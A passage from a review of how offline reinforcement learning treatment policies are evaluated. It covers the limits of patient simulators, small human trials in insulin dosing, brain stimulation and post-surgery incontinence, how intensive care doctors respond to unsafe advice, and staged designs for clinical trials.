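When the policy was trained and tested on the same patient model, the limit removed 63% to 75% of the unsafe hours with almost no worsening of SOFA scores. When it was trained on a model of other patients, the limit made no consistent difference. A policy can stay within the limit on its training model and still exceed it in a patient who responds differently. The limit also applied only at decision times, so lactate could rise between them. Most patients had no unsafe hours, so these averages depend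 largely on a few very ill patients. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

The equations also make vasopressors look worse than they are. In them, the drug raises lactate and reduces urine output, and its use adds to the SOFA score. Blood pressure, the main reason for giving it, isn't among the six measurements. The neural network could learn some benefit from the records, but the equations alone would favour withholding the drug. A second *MedGym* environment, for acute hypotension, does include blood pressure, but its published results include no unconstrained policies for comparison.

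### Simulated doctors and hidden causes

The other simulators simplify too. The diabetes model leaves out stress, exercise and illness, all of which affect glucose. *EpiCare* generates its diseases at random, and its simulated clinician follows a short rule. The clinician knows the average effect of each treatment, gives more weight to what has recently worked for the patient, and avoids anything that would worsen an already severe symptom. Because the rule is so simple, outperforming this clinician doesn't show that a policy would outperform a real doctor.

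A more serious gap is the lack of hidden confounding. In *EpiCare* and the insulin studies, the simulated clinicians base their decisions only on information that the algorithm also receives, whereas real doctors also act on information missing from the records. Good results in these simulators therefore show that a method can handle limited data, but do not show whether it can handle confounding.

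*MedGym* has the opposite problem, because its patient models come from real records. If a model wrongly represents vasopressors as the cause of decline in patients who were already dying, a policy that avoids the drugs will do well in the simulator because of that error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting recorded outcomes accurately doesn't validate the model for treatments that patients never received, and they advise against using it to predict real treatment effects.

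Researchers could create confounding by letting a simulated clinician act on a fact and then deleting it from the records. *EpiCare* already includes an "oracle" clinician with access to the hidden disease state. Training constrained and unconstrained policies on the oracle's records, with that state removed, would show how much protection a constraint gives when doctors act on information missing from the training data.

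## Testing with clinicians and patients

Human studies can test whether clinicians judge a policy's recommendations safe. They can also test whether clinicians follow the recommendations and whether patients benefit, which simulated patients can't show. These are separate questions, because clinicians can misjudge which advice would help their patients.

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026, and only three included a prospective human trial. Their list isn't complete (it omits Emerson and colleagues' insulin simulations, for example), but human trials are clearly rare. None of the three trials took place in intensive care, although 36 of the 50 studies used a version of MIMIC.

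*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy that controls a brain implant. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested one that recommends insulin doses. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that adjusts an exercise and bladder-training programme after prostate surgery.

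| Trial | Patients and design | Limits on the policy | Clinicians' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 4, compared with constant stimulation | Offline screening before each visit | Tests during monthly clinic visits |
| Wang and colleagues | 16, no control group, up to 5 days | Training penalty for departing from clinicians' doses | Could reject any dose |
| Fan and colleagues | 16, no control group, 3 months | Fixed list of actions within safety ranges | Reviewed uncertain recommendations |

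### Brain stimulation in four patients

Approved implants for Parkinson's disease deliver electrical pulses of a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. Gao and colleagues developed a policy that adjusts the strength in response to electrical activity in the brain. Between patient visits, they trained new policies on all the data collected so far, estimated each one's value offline, and used the most promising at the next visit.

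The policy controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used significantly less energy. Results from four patients show that the approach can work, but not that it would work equally well for most people with the disease.

The trial also provides a rare check of offline estimates against results in patients, and the estimates ranked the policies accurately. But the data were unusually suitable because, early in learning, the researchers could use a controller that chose the strength at random within a set range. Random choices aren't made for hidden medical reasons, and they cover the whole range. Hospital records have neither advantage, so this success is little evidence of how accurate offline estimates are for sepsis.

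### Insulin, from expert review to the ward

Wang and colleagues trained their policy on the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. It learned partly by treating simulated patients and partly by imitating clinicians' doses, which discouraged unusual doses but didn't rule them out. The simulated patients' predicted glucose was wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average, about the width of the target range before meals (5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L). Every reading below 3.9 mmol/L received the same reward of −1, so training didn't penalize a life-threatening low more than a mild one. These limitations make it important for a physician to check each dose.

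Before the trial, three specialists reviewed recommendations without knowing who or what had produced them. For 226 doses, the policy differed from the panel's preferred dose by 1.18 units on average. Junior physicians differed by 1.46 units, intermediate ones by 1.27 and senior ones by 0.95. In cases from another hospital, the panel preferred the policy's plan to the treating physician's 64% of the time, and 66% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later. This is good evidence that specialists find the doses reasonable, but a policy that corrected a mistake the specialists shared would score worse in such a review.

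Next, endocrinologists reviewed 40 plans at the bedside and decided whether to use them. They repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks and adopted 77.5%, more than the first time. They may have learned when the system was reliable or just become used to it.

In the trial, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and time in the healthy range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time with low glucose barely changed. However, these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected clinicians' own adjustments to lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same reduction they observed. Without a control group, there is no reason to think the policy did better than ordinary care.

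None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but this is weak evidence of safety in such a small group. Even if the true risk were 17%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

A randomised trial gives much better evidence of benefit. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 inpatients to dosing by either a computer system with physician review or senior physicians alone. Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system was non-inferior, but they did not show that it was better. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia.

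Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier insulin trial, but they describe this system only as based on artificial intelligence and machine learning, so the trial doesn't count as a fourth test of offline reinforcement learning. It is still a good model for testing offline reinforcement learning policies, because it compared the system with experienced doctors and recorded every departure from its advice. Physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The other eight could have been dangerous, so the result applies to the system with a physician's review, not to the system alone.

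Other randomised evidence on insulin is similarly limited. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including this one. The trials found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but they were short and small, one with six participants. They also tested very different technologies, from dose calculators to conversational assistants, so their combined safety record can't be credited to any single method.

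### What a pilot with a fixed list of actions can establish

Many men leak urine after prostate surgery, and pelvic floor exercises help only if the men keep doing them. Fan and colleagues developed an app that chooses from a fixed list of changes to the exercise programme, such as adding 15 minutes of exercise. Safety ranges prevent abrupt changes, and clinicians can add rules for individual patients. The app refers uncertain recommendations to clinicians.

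The pilot shows that patients in their sixties and seventies will use such a system. They opened it 5.2 times a day on average, and 11 of the 16 patients met the target for use. The pilot also shows that a hospital can deliver a learned policy within a framework that clinicians control. These results are worthwhile for a feasibility study, since a larger trial would fail if patients stopped using the app.

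The pilot can't show that the policy reduced leakage. Median leakage fell from 7 episodes a day to 4, but 11 of the men were only one to three months past surgery, when many patients are recovering anyway. Fan and colleagues call the findings exploratory because the study was small and had no control group. The pilot also can't show whether the fixed list prevented any harm, because every patient had the same restrictions.

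The reward covers adherence, engagement and the avoidance of abrupt changes, but not leakage, which responds slowly and varies between patients. Leaving leakage out makes learning more stable, but the app could then favour exercises that patients are willing to do over exercises that reduce leakage. A larger trial should therefore use leakage as its main outcome.

### Intensive care doctors and unsafe advice

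The most prominent recent study of vasopressors is OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. It used reinforcement learning to study when to start vasopressin, a type of vasopressor. OVISS is a large retrospective study rather than a clinical trial, and Frost and colleagues list it as evaluated only on past records. Its data came from four sources, including MIMIC-IV, so its findings are less likely to reflect one hospital's habits, but unmeasured confounding could affect all four.

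The evidence on how intensive care doctors respond to advice is better. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 doctors to treat six simulated sepsis patients each, in a realistic room with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

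| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |

The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases where doctors only asked for a second opinion. Doctors didn't stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, which would have gone ahead unless someone else intervened. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

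Rejecting safe advice also reduces a system's potential benefit. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the study, doctors would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of those they stopped would be safe.

Doctors can also be influenced by advice without accepting it. After unsafe advice, the average vasopressor dose changed by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is large compared with typical doses of 0.1 to 0.2. Explanations didn't seem to help much. The 19 doctors whose gaze the researchers could track looked more at the computer screen when the advice was unsafe, but not more at the explanations on it.

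The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which are easier to notice than moderate errors. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion study of the same experiment, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Real errors would often be less obvious, so the 83% figure is probably optimistic.

Constraining a policy to limit rare doses removes many of the extreme recommendations that a doctor would have caught anyway. The errors that remain look more like normal practice, so doctors may be less likely to notice them. A hospital therefore can't assume that the constraint and the doctor's review protect patients independently.

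### Whether small changes are easier to accept

None of these studies tested whether doctors more readily accept a policy that changes only a few parts of their practice. Lee and colleagues designed their diuretic method partly to minimise disruption to clinical work, but they evaluated it only on past records.

The bedside simulation provides some indirect evidence, since doctors rejected extreme doses more often. But those doses were both unusual and dangerous, and it is unclear which of these led doctors to reject them. Doctors' initial doses also varied widely for the same patient, so a recommendation close to the average doctor's choice may be far from what the doctor at the bedside had in mind.

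Researchers could test this directly with the same kind of simulation, randomly assigning doctors to see advice from either a sparse policy or an unrestricted one with a similar estimated value. Both sets of advice would include good and bad recommendations. The sparse policy would have an advantage if doctors accepted more of its good advice without accepting more of its bad advice.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

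Wang and colleagues moved from blinded review to bedside use and then to a small trial. A more dangerous treatment needs an extra stage before doctors see any recommendations.

In *silent running*, the hospital runs the policy on current patients' data but hides its output. Researchers can check whether measurements arrive on time, how often the policy would change treatment, and how often it would breach a safety rule. The rules could come from a list of hazards, like the four that *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined for the AI Clinician. If the policy was expected to change 5% of decisions but would change 20%, the patients or the data probably differ from those it learned from. Silent running doesn't put patients at risk from the advice, but it can't show whether the policy would help them.

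The next stage is supervised use, in which a doctor must approve every recommendation. Doctors should record their intended dose before they see the advice, as in the bedside simulation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a doctor already agreed with the advice or was persuaded by it. Doctors should also explain why they reject a recommendation, and junior doctors need a senior colleague to consult.

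A randomised trial makes sense only after this, and it remains necessary even if doctors like the system. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney-injury alert that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in practice. If the same doctors treat both trial groups, they may apply what they learn from the system to the control patients. Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients can reduce this problem.

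The trial should concentrate on patients whose treatment the policy would change. In the diuretic study, the policy lowered estimated mortality from 6.2% to 5.7% overall. A trial would need about 35,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among patients who passed through the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, so a trial limited to them would need only about 1,800 per group. If the estimates are right, the smaller trial would be feasible at a few large hospitals.

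Researchers also need to set stopping rules before the trial begins. Suppose severe hypoglycaemia normally affects 1% of patients, and the trial pauses if it affects at least three of the first 50 who receive the policy's advice. If the policy adds no risk, the chance of a pause is 1.4%. The chance is 89% if the policy raises the risk to 10%, but only 46% if it raises the risk to 5%. The rule usually catches a very dangerous policy early, but detecting smaller increases in harm requires further checks as the trial continues. An independent committee should make these checks, because the system's developers have an interest in continuing.

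### Testing the constraint itself

A trial that compares a constrained policy with usual care tests the whole system. If patients do well, the constraint may have protected them, or the policy may have been safe without it. Finding out which requires comparing constrained and unconstrained versions that are otherwise identical. None of the human trials above did this.

Giving patients an unconstrained policy would often be unethical, since researchers add the constraint because they suspect the policy is dangerous without it. Researchers can instead run the constrained and unconstrained versions on the same simulated patients, and give only the constrained version to real ones. If the constrained version's simulated results match those in the trial, the simulator becomes more credible. But this check covers only treatments that the constrained version uses, and the simulator could still be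 wrong about others that the unconstrained version may choose.

During the trial, the hospital could also run the unconstrained version silently, record its recommendations, and ask specialists to review the cases where the two versions differ, without telling them which version made which recommendation. This would show how many apparently dangerous recommendations the constraint blocked, and how many reasonable ones. If two levels of strictness both seem safe enough for patients, researchers could also randomise patients between them to measure the effect of strictness directly.
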